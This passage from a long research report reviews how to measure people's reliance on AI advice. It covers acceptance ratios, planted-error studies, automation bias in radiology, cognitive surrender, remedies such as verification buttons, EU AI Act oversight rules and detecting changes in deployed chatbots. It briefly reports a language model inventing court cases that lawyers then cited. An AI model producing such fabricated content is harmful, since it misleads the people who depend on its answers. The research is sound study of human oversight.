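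This sum changes how we should interpret the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues. They asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier. Half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the classifier. The classifier was usually right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them, which gave them enough wrong advice to study.

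| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Mean trust rating (1–7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Explanations in the form of highlighted words raised RAIR, the rate at which people gave up a wrong answer for right advice, from 29.6% to 38.9%. This result was right at the usual threshold of significance (*p* = 0.05). The trust rating barely moved, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the change. Without explanations, people gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they gave up a wrong answer for right advice, so they seem to have ignored most advice, good or bad. Schemmer and colleagues instead interpret this group's RSR of 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With explanations, people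 switched to wrong advice 30.5% of the time and to right advice 38.9% of the time, which suggests some ability to tell the difference.

Reporting only one of the ratios can make a trade-off look like an improvement. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI in general. A combined score can hide the same problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised its overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but there was no evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

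Estimating the ratios requires many cases in which the user and the AI disagree. If an AI is right 95% of the time, its users are right 80% of the time on their own, and their errors are independent, then 50 questions produce about ten cases for RAIR and two for RSR. Getting 40 cases for RSR would take 1,000 questions. Researchers therefore plant errors or select difficult cases, as Schemmer and colleagues did, but the system they test is then less reliable than the one people will use later.

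Asking for a first answer may also change behaviour. It is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means making people think before they accept advice, and Raees and Papangelis list it among the interventions that have improved reliance. People may therefore look more careful in a two-step study than they are at work. Study participants are also rarely the people who would use the system in their jobs. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 relied on lay participants or crowd workers.

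### Following too often, or following the wrong advice

A *calibration curve* takes account of how likely the advice was to be right when the user saw it, which neither ratio does. The evaluator groups cases by how reliable the system is on them, then plots the share of advice that users followed in each group. A flat curve means that people rely on the system equally whether it is strong or weak on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) proposes such curves for language models, using controlled studies with planted errors.

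When users' trust is plotted against a system's accuracy, the ideal curve is a diagonal, with 70% confidence in a system that is right 70% of the time. The ideal curve for reliance, or how often users follow the system when they disagree with it, is a step. Users should ignore the system until it is more likely to be right than they are, and then follow it every time. Suppose a user and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, the AI is right in 70% of such disagreements, and the user has no way to tell which. Following the AI every time gives 70% accuracy, while following it at random 70% of the time gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Accepting some wrong advice is therefore not evidence that a user relied on the AI too much.

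Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build a measure on this idea. They define the *reliance level* as the probability that the user chooses the AI's answer when the two disagree, and then compare four scores:

- *R*₀, the baseline, is the score from always following either the AI or the human, whichever does better alone.
- *R*, the benchmark, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and knows how likely each is to be right.
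- *R*ᵐ is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI as often as the real users did, but picks the best cases in which to do so.
- *B* is the score of the real users.

The difference *R* − *R*₀ is the most that combining human and AI can add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

Reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

Discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

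Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. In the example with 200 questions, *R*₀ is 150 correct answers, the AI's own score. If the ideal decision-maker could always tell who was right, *R* would be 190, because both were wrong in ten cases. That leaves 40 more correct answers to gain.

The willing group followed the AI in 67 of 100 disagreements. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow it equally often would accept all 60 pieces of correct advice and 7 wrong ones, and score 183. The wary group followed the AI in only 31 disagreements, and an ideal decision-maker held to that rate would score at most 161.

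| Group | Reliance level | *R*ᵐ | *B* | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 67% | 183 | 153 | 17.5% | 75% |
| Wary | 31% | 161 | 153 | 72.5% | 20% |
| Random | 67% | 183 | 143 | 17.5% | 100% |

The two groups with equal accuracy need different help. Simply telling the wary group how accurate the AI is might improve their accuracy, but it would do little for the willing group, who need some way to recognise wrong advice.

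Guo and colleagues applied the measure to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The people and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not improve results further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so lowering people's trust would not have addressed the main problem.

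In another of the experiments, Lai and Tan's study of deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it beat nearly every result they achieved. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from the human answers, so participants had almost no opportunity to outperform the AI.

The main difficulty is estimating the benchmark. Each participant may see a given hotel review or test question only once, which leaves too little data to estimate how likely the AI was to be right on that kind of case. Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper bound that treats the recorded outcomes as if an ideal decision-maker could have known them, and confirmed their conclusions with a coarser method that groups similar cases. Discrimination loss may still include errors that no real person could have spotted, and so may the 75% in the example above.

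Real users can also check the advice before deciding, an option the measure leaves out. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) includes this option in 324 scenarios with stated costs and probabilities. It tests language models that have to decide whether to rely on a partner, so its scores don't measure human trust. In one scenario, a check costs 0.30 and reduces the expected loss by 0.046, yet six of the seven models chose to check. The same comparison applies to people, so a person who skips a check is not careless if it would cost more than the errors it is likely to prevent.

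### When the advice is a page of text

These measures work best with short advice that is either right or wrong. Suppose the administrator asks a chatbot why her query has slowed down. She gets 400 words with five suggestions, tries two, ignores one and asks follow-up questions about the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that these older measures fail in such conversations because there may be no single piece of advice or moment of decision.

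One older measure copes with partial adoption, as long as the answer is a number. *Weight of advice* is the distance a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance they could have moved:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the administrator expects a repair to take 20 minutes, the chatbot estimates 60, and she plans for 50, she has moved 30 of the 40 minutes toward its estimate, so the weight is 30/40, or 0.75. For text, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing the user's draft with the final version, by counting edits or measuring similarity in meaning, for both sentences and whole paragraphs. They also suggest recording which parts of an answer people accept.

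Text similarity measures how much of an answer a person adopted, not how carefully they checked it. An engineer who copies an answer word for word may have tested each claim first. A student may rewrite every sentence and still keep a false fact. Recording which claims a person accepts takes more work but comes closer to measuring the two ratios, because the evaluator knows which claims are wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues also propose tracking clicks on sources and follow-up questions. Heavy reliance with little checking may be a warning sign even when the answers are right.

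The missing first decision is harder to replace. If the administrator opened the chatbot before forming a view, she has no earlier answer to switch from. The evaluator could ask her to guess first, but that would change the task. The evaluator could instead randomly assign some people to work without the chatbot. This shows the chatbot's average effect, but not which individuals would have been right without it. In a long conversation, an early suggestion may also shape the user's later questions, so Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring influence turn by turn.

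Many questions have no agreed right answer, so the two ratios cannot be calculated for them, because both require advice that is known to be right or wrong. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines how people choose, for personal and moral advice, between AI advisers that share their conclusion and advisers that share their values. It cites earlier evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. If a chatbot tells someone who hoped to leave her job that she should, she may rely on the advice or may just enjoy hearing it.

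For such cases, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by the user's outcome. A user who relied on the model did so appropriately if they reached the desired outcome, and over-relied if they did not. A user who did not rely on the model under-relied if they missed an outcome they could have reached only by relying on it. The outcome can be measured at once for a factual question, but perhaps only days or weeks later for advice or a plan.

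This extends measurement to many more uses, but the result depends on luck as well as judgement. A person who follows sound advice to take a job, and loses it when the company closes, would count as over-reliant. The definition of under-reliance also depends on what would have happened if the same person had relied on the model, which nobody can observe. Comparing randomised groups could show whether access to a model improves outcomes on average, but not which of the three categories each user belongs in.

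### Estimating trust while the system runs

All these measures produce a result after the session. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) tried to compare trust with trustworthiness while people were using a chatbot. Fifteen participants worked on hiring, financial or legal tasks, five on each, and the software logged 144 steps. It scored the system's trustworthiness and the user's trust from 0 to 1. If the trust score was higher by more than a set threshold, the software recorded over-trust and advised the user to verify the output. If the trust score was lower by more than the threshold, the software recorded under-trust and told the user that the system generally performs well.

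Whether the person accepted each response made up about 85% of the user's score, and ratings made up the rest. For the system's score, a hidden observer injected faults and corrections and entered by hand how serious each one was. A formula for combining conflicting evidence then turned these entries into a score.

In one legal session, two planted faults lowered the system's score from 0.925 to 0.492. The user's score was still 0.876, so the log showed over-trust of 0.384. One step later, the user's score fell to 0.650. At least part of the over-trust arose because the software lowered the system's score before the user had seen the faulty response and updated the user's score only afterwards. This delay may also be why the scores look like those of a person slowly losing misplaced trust.

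The starting scores had a similar problem. The system's score started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), while the users' scores started at an average of 0.658, based on a questionnaire. All 15 sessions therefore began in under-trust, even though the participants' average intention to trust the chatbot was 5.0 out of 7. MMLU does not measure how well a model analyses a particular legal case, and a questionnaire score of 0.658 does not mean that a person expects 65.8% of the answers to be right.

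Ding and colleagues set the lowest threshold for legal tasks because mistakes there seemed riskiest. But the gaps between the scores were smaller in those sessions, so the software intervened least often there, on 64% of steps, compared with 69% in hiring and 82% in finance. Overall, it intervened on 103 of the 144 steps, often enough that Parasuraman and Riley's warning about false alarms seems relevant. When the written warning appeared on its own, the user's score stayed the same on 21 of 26 over-trust steps.

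The user's score did not change in 16 of the 25 logged events in which the system's score fell. Those users may have missed the fault, or noticed it and accepted the response anyway. Corrections narrowed the gap between the two scores on all six over-trust steps where the observer used them, but we can learn little about people from this result because a correction automatically raised the system's score.

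Given these faults, Ding and colleagues sensibly conclude that a future version should record the evidence behind each score, because the difference between two totals does not show which one is wrong. They also want tasks in which the quality of each option is known independently. A two-step study already has such a reference. Without one, CRiDiT mostly compares one estimate with another. Because the study had only 15 participants and used unvalidated scoring rules, it is better evidence about the difficulties of live measurement than about how people trust chatbots.

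### Is well-calibrated trust the right goal?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to the goal of matching trust to what a system deserves. By bidirectional alignment they mean that people and AI systems adjust to each other and work out together what is uncertain. They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The advice is correct, but the hiker who follows it finds no shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury.

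Measures of reliance would record a success, because the path really was shorter. Benk and Sokol argue that the hiker's difficulty was deciding what mattered, and then how to choose, before choosing a path. Trusting the tool was only one way to deal with the uncertainty. The hiker could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called someone with more experience.

They distinguish *small-world* problems, where the options and possible consequences are known, from *large-world* problems, where some of them are unknown or cannot be known. Calibration needs a standard of correctness, a fixed set of options and stable goals, and large-world problems may lack all three. They make the same argument in reply to Guo and colleagues, whose ideal decision-maker can be defined only after someone has defined the problem.

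The hiker example is weaker than it first appears. Lee and See always treat trust as relative to a person's own goals. If the hiker's goal was to get down safely, a tool that only compared distances deserved little trust for that purpose, however accurate its distances were. Lee and See's concept of specificity covers this difference between purposes. The example therefore shows that an evaluator can score the wrong question, which is a fault more in how studies measure trust than in the idea of calibration.

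Large-world problems can contain small-world ones. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented. How to argue the case may have been a large-world problem, but whether the cited cases existed was a small-world one, and calibrated trust would have helped with it. Small-world problems can also be harder than Benk and Sokol suggest when they cite the view that a decision is nearly trivial once the structure and states of a problem are given. The law-school questions each had four fixed options and one right answer, and people still followed the AI when it was wrong.

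Their point about stable goals is harder to answer. An agent that helps people decide how to spend $2,000 may change what they want, and therefore how they judge its advice. Neither the two ratios nor the measure by Guo and colleagues can detect this, because all three take the right answer as given.

Benk and Sokol support the stronger claim in their title, that trust *hinders* alignment, with a conceptual argument, not an experiment. They also acknowledge that trust is not irrelevant and that calibration works for well-defined problems. One possible test would give some people a tool that recommends an option and others a tool that first asks about their goals and alternatives. If the second group made better decisions even though both groups could tell good advice from bad equally well, calibration would be leaving out something important. Benk and Sokol admit that deciding what counts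 as a better decision would be difficult, because few people would call the hiker's choice a success after the injury, even if the reasoning was sound.

Bashir and colleagues give a different reason to be cautious about trust as a goal. They model repeated dealings between users, who can pay to check a system, and developers, who can save money by making it unsafe. In the model, safe systems become widely used when punishment for an unsafe product costs developers more than making it safe, and when checking is cheap enough for users to do occasionally. If users came to trust a safe system so fully that they never checked it, developers would have one less reason to keep it safe.

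## Do people notice an AI system's errors, and what helps them recover?

Many users miss an AI system's errors even when they check its output. Surveys give only a partial picture of how often people notice errors, because respondents cannot report false answers that convinced them. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all from Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used such tools, 68% had encountered a hallucination, 18% had not and 14% were unsure. More than half of those who had encountered one recognised it by the poor quality of the content.

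About half of the users (49%) said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Some relied on the answers for everyday questions but not for important ones. When asked about checking, 38% said they always verified answers, 51% sometimes and 11% never. Users probably check less than they reported, since some who claimed to check everything also admitted accepting summaries uncritically. At least two people seem to have lost trust during the survey, when the questionnaire showed them an example of a hallucination.

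To find out how many errors people miss, an evaluator has to know where the errors are. In practice this usually means planting them.

### How to build an error test

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as identifying the main themes in reviews of an app. For each task, an AI model had prepared a plan and a draft. Three of the plans contained one error each (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), and the drafts followed the faulty plans. All participants saw the same texts, so differences between participants could not be due to random variation in the AI's output. Participants wrote feedback on each draft, and the researchers scored whether it identified the planted error or, in the two clean tasks, correctly found none.

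Without clean tasks, a participant who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the design. Each type of error appeared in only one task, so nobody can tell whether the error was hard to spot or the task was hard. An evaluator can avoid this by rotating the errors so that each task contains each type for some participants. Task difficulty also affects how people judge the system after an error. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier findings that people judge a system less accurate when it fails at something easy.

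The first measure is how often people detect errors and how often they raise false alarms. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught bigger errors more often, finding 29% of those two points off and 55% of those four points off.

Time to detection shows whether users catch an error before they act on it. Reporting the share of all errors that users find within one minute, within five minutes and by the end of the session is safer than averaging detection time over only the errors they found. With that average, a design would look excellent if users found the easy errors quickly and missed the rest.

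Correction should be measured separately from noticing, by whether the finished work is right, because people may notice an error and leave it or replace it with another. The experts in *EduPanel* changed their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% of cases where it was right. *EduPanel* interprets this as a gap between noticing and acting, but an expert who disagrees with a wrong AI rating has good reason to keep her own.

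The last measure is the harm that remains. Suppose a database assistant sometimes invents a command option, which the server rejects, and sometimes leaves out a warning that a command deletes data.

| Planted error | Planted | Noticed | Corrected in time | Cost of each one left | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented option | 50 | 45 | 40 | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Missing warning | 50 | 15 | 10 | 4 hours | 160 hours |

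A redesign that helped users fix every invented option would raise the overall correction rate from 50% to 60% but save only 50 minutes of almost 161 hours.

It is uncertain whether people generally miss omissions more often than false statements. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of omissions and false statements alike.

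### How many errors to plant

The obvious choice is the real system's error rate, which varies greatly between models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on questions that it cannot answer correctly. It reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). These rates cover only the questions that a model cannot answer correctly, so the share of all questions that get a false answer is lower. If two models each knew the answer to 70% of a user's questions, one that guessed on 59% of the rest would give false answers to 17.7% of all questions, and one that guessed on 4% would do so for 1.2%.

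Studies that plant errors at such low rates are expensive because they need many sessions, as tests for rare faults do. Most studies therefore plant far more errors than users would normally meet. This makes participants more watchful, as research on visual search has shown.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains that people who expect few targets demand more evidence before they report one. Their ability to tell a target from its surroundings changes much less. People still miss fewer targets in total when targets are rarer. At Wolfe's rates, they would miss 35 targets in 1,000 images when half contain one, and 3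 when 1% do. Likewise, a more reliable AI system can cause its users less harm overall, even though they catch a smaller share of its errors.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, directly tested the effect of planting targets. Their 102 participants looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. In another block, they added 50 displays, all or half of which contained a T, and told participants after each added display whether it had contained one. With these added displays, participants found more of the real targets and took 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76 to decide that a display had none. In later experiments, the benefit came mainly from the belief that targets were common, and it appeared only for targets that resembled the planted ones.

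A planted-error test is therefore likely to overstate how many errors of the same kind people catch in daily use. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, three out of five tasks contained errors, which is far above a rate of 1.2%. Evaluators can run the test at two error rates and measure how far detection falls at the lower one. They can also begin with a stretch of mostly correct output, so that participants form a realistic expectation of how often errors occur.

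These results come from studies that used pictures, and the effect may be weaker in a chat. Caruso and colleagues cite studies of road hazards and blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report a target when it was rare, but only if they learned after each trial whether they had been right. Chatbot users seldom get such prompt feedback. However, research on automation shows a similar pattern. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when a system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the job by hand.

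The error rate also affects how useful objections appear. About a quarter of the ratings in *EduPanel* contained planted errors. With the experts' catch and false-alarm rates, roughly 59% of their objections would be justified. If only 2% of ratings were wrong and the experts' rates stayed the same, 8% of their objections would be justified, and a manager might conclude that the experts were wasting time.

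Checking may not be worth the time when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) assumes that checking one line of a financial statement takes 3 minutes and that a missed error wastes 10 hours. A full check takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of statements contain an error. Checking a single line can be worthwhile at a lower error rate. The reviewer in the experiment, an AI model, caught 32% of errors this way, so one lookup saves time on average if more than 1.6% of statements are wrong. People may catch more or fewer errors, but the same calculation applies.

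### The ethics of planting errors

Telling participants exactly what to look for would spoil the test, so planting errors usually involves some deception. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar studied 477 people who believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave them false information, including a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. This is much riskier than planting a wrong answer to an arithmetic puzzle, because a participant who remembered the claim but forgot the correction could be harmed.

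Evaluators who plant errors can reduce the risk to participants by choosing errors whose consequences end with the session. They can ask people to consent to a study that withholds some information, then correct each planted error individually at the end and let participants withdraw their data afterwards. If evaluators said only that "some answers were wrong", participants would be unsure which ones to disregard.

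Planting errors in live work is harder to justify, because a missed error could end up in a patient's record. Airports already do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was not real. The system also records their scores, and those who fall below a monthly standard must retrain. An office that planted errors in AI drafts would similarly be monitoring its staff, even if it only wanted to learn about the software. Planting errors may not improve performance more than the alternatives do. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

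### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand over part of a task, as with a calculator, but keep thinking about it. They ran three experiments using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

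In the first experiment, 359 people each solved seven puzzles in a laboratory. Two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the rest. It added a short, confident explanation either way.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles on which people consulted it | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
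| Advice followed, when consulted | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Correct answers, all puzzles | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% versus 65%), though about half of its advice was wrong. In the third experiment, which measured confidence on each puzzle, people were about as confident in their answers when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

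The 79.8% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. The wrong advice was the answer many people would have given anyway, and Shaw and Nave did not ask for a first answer, so their data cannot separate people the chatbot swayed from people who already agreed. The random assignment gives a better estimate. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points across all puzzles. If it affected only people who opened the chat, the drop was about 27 points on the puzzles where they opened it.

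The answers also don't measure how much people thought. Shaw and Nave count every wrong answer that matches the chatbot's as surrender, and every successful rejection of wrong advice as offloading. Someone who worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would still count as having surrendered.

Following the chatbot was also often sensible. At the accuracy rates in the table, access to it improves overall results if it is right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave agree that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. But users did not distinguish good advice from bad very well, which would matter most on questions where a generally reliable system fails.

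The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Accuracy without the chatbot fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used it at least twice, accuracy on puzzles with wrong advice fell from 20.4% to 12.1%.

In the third experiment, with 450 participants, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and also followed right advice slightly more often. The experiment cannot show whether the money or the feedback made the difference. The feedback also showed participants how unreliable the chatbot was, which users would rarely learn so quickly outside the experiment.

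Money and feedback raised accuracy with wrong advice from 30.7% to 45.5%, but the improvement is smaller than it looks because accuracy without the chatbot also rose, from 42.4% to 64.2%. The gap between the two grew from about 12 points to 19, so wrong advice still lowered accuracy by at least as much as before.

A test of this kind should also let people decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that wrong advice made people less willing to say they didn't know, even when they had an incentive to be accurate. The AI in the study was almost always wrong, so the effect of a mostly reliable one remains untested.

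### Are experts safer?

Aviation researchers were the first to describe *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. The clearest estimate in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

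Experience helped more in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both cases. However, the study had only nine readers, or three per level of experience if the groups were equal.

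People may be more likely to correct an AI's error than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching a correct decision when the wrong first opinion came from an AI rather than a human. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

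### Which remedies work?

Of the users Ryser and colleagues surveyed, 20% suggested that chatbots should cite their sources, 18% suggested training or guidelines for users, and 16% suggested clear warnings. Several wanted a confidence score. Liao and Sundar tested an assistant that wrote in either a more or a less conversational style. It came with a small warning icon, an optional button for checking the answer, a button that people had to press to continue, or none of these. The more conversational style made false health information seem more credible. McVerry (2026) writes in the university's report, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, that the icon alone was not enough and that trust fell only among people who pressed a button. Nearly half of the people given the optional button chose to use it.

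People who press an optional button may already have been more sceptical, so the compulsory button is the better test of verification. But every answer in the study was false, so the experiment cannot show whether verification helps people tell true answers from false ones or just makes them more suspicious. Optional tools also fail to reach the people who need them most. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that some users always checked a chatbot's answers and others never did, and that a warmer style made people agree with wrong answers more often.

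Sources can help or harm, depending on how people use them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), participants checked factual claims that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. When they saw the evidence and search results but not the AI's verdict, they did better on cases the AI had judged correctly and no worse on the others. When the display included the AI's verdict, confidence and explanation, they relied on the AI too much. They gained most when it was right and lost most when it was wrong, and did not improve overall.

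Stating the AI's confidence can therefore add to the problem it is meant to solve. Showing two candidate answers is another way to convey doubt. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), this helped people when the AI's answer was right, but did not help significantly when it was wrong.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that cognitive forcing steps, such as asking people for their own judgement first, reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. It also reports an exception. In a study with 373 participants, three such steps failed to reduce the bias in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Ghosh and colleagues note that in earlier work people often found the most effective steps frustrating.

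Their own experiment compared a prompt about what the AI's plan assumed with a what-if prompt about changing a key step. People missed fewer errors with the assumptions prompt than with the what-if prompt, but not significantly fewer than with no prompt. Participants nevertheless found the what-if prompt more helpful. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, linked the assumptions prompt to less accurate feedback than no prompt. That analysis also reversed the ranking of the tasks, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Until they clear this up, the experiment is weak support for their recommendation to use the assumptions prompt.

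| Remedy | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning icon | Not tested | No drop in trust | Almost none |
| Verification button | Not tested | Less trust among those who press it | An extra step, which about half skip if they can |
| Evidence without a verdict | Accuracy 79.3%, against 61.5% unaided | No loss | Time to read the evidence |
| The AI's two likeliest answers | Accuracy up 17.4 points | No significant gain | A second answer to weigh |
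| Verdict, confidence and explanation | Large gain | Large loss | Reading time, and misplaced reliance |
| Question about assumptions | No significant change | No significant gain over no prompt | An extra step, but no significant rise in workload |
| Payment and feedback | 92.2% follow the advice, against 87.6% | 42.3% reject it, against 20.0% | Money, and someone who knows the answers |

Showing evidence without a verdict has the best record of these, but people use assistants to avoid reading the evidence. Human review can still be worth the effort. According to *For the record*, it cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note.

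### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Providers must also enable these people to remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

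Under the original Act, Article 14 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Providers should check the latest amended text of Article 113 for the current dates.

Article 14's standard of awareness is modest, because it sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer has to catch. A provider could meet it with a training course and a notice on the screen. In the study by Liao and Sundar, however, a warning icon meant to raise awareness did not reduce trust in false answers. Only a planted-error test would show whether overseers catch any errors.

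## How can a change in a system's behaviour be detected?

A planted-error test describes the system as it was on the day of the test. If the provider changes it afterwards, users may meet more errors, fewer errors or errors they have not learned to look for. To detect such a change, an evaluator needs at least two measurements and a way to tell a real difference from chance. A product can change in several places, so it also helps to know where to look.

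### Where changes arise

Suppose the database administrator's assistant stops warning that a command deletes data. The provider may have changed the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the output. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways to change weights, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) and quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save money).

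The provider may instead have edited the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described such an edit to Claude Code, its programming assistant. A new line limited the length of the model's messages, which hurt the quality of its code. Anthropic removed the line after four days. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt.

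Filters around the model can block an answer, and routers decide which model or server handles a request. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers change weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure while the address that other software calls stays the same.

The chat product adds its own settings, tools and memory, and two of the three faults in Claude Code arose at this level. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, and a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. Developers who used the same models through the API, which lets other programs call a model, were unaffected, so an evaluator who tested only through the API would have found nothing wrong.

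Behaviour can also change in the course of one conversation, without any update, because each reply becomes part of the input for the next.

An evaluator can narrow down the cause by keeping some of these layers constant. A *pinned version* is a fixed, identifiable copy of a model. If it keeps giving the warning through the API while the chat product stops, and the product uses that same version, the weights probably didn't cause the change.

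### Counting changed outcomes

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for weighing the value, cost and risk of deployed language models, propose a simple measure of drift. The evaluator sends the same requests to two versions of a system and sorts the replies by outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. Drift is the probability that the two outcomes differ:

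*D* = Pr[*g*₁(*x*) ≠ *g*₂(*x*)]

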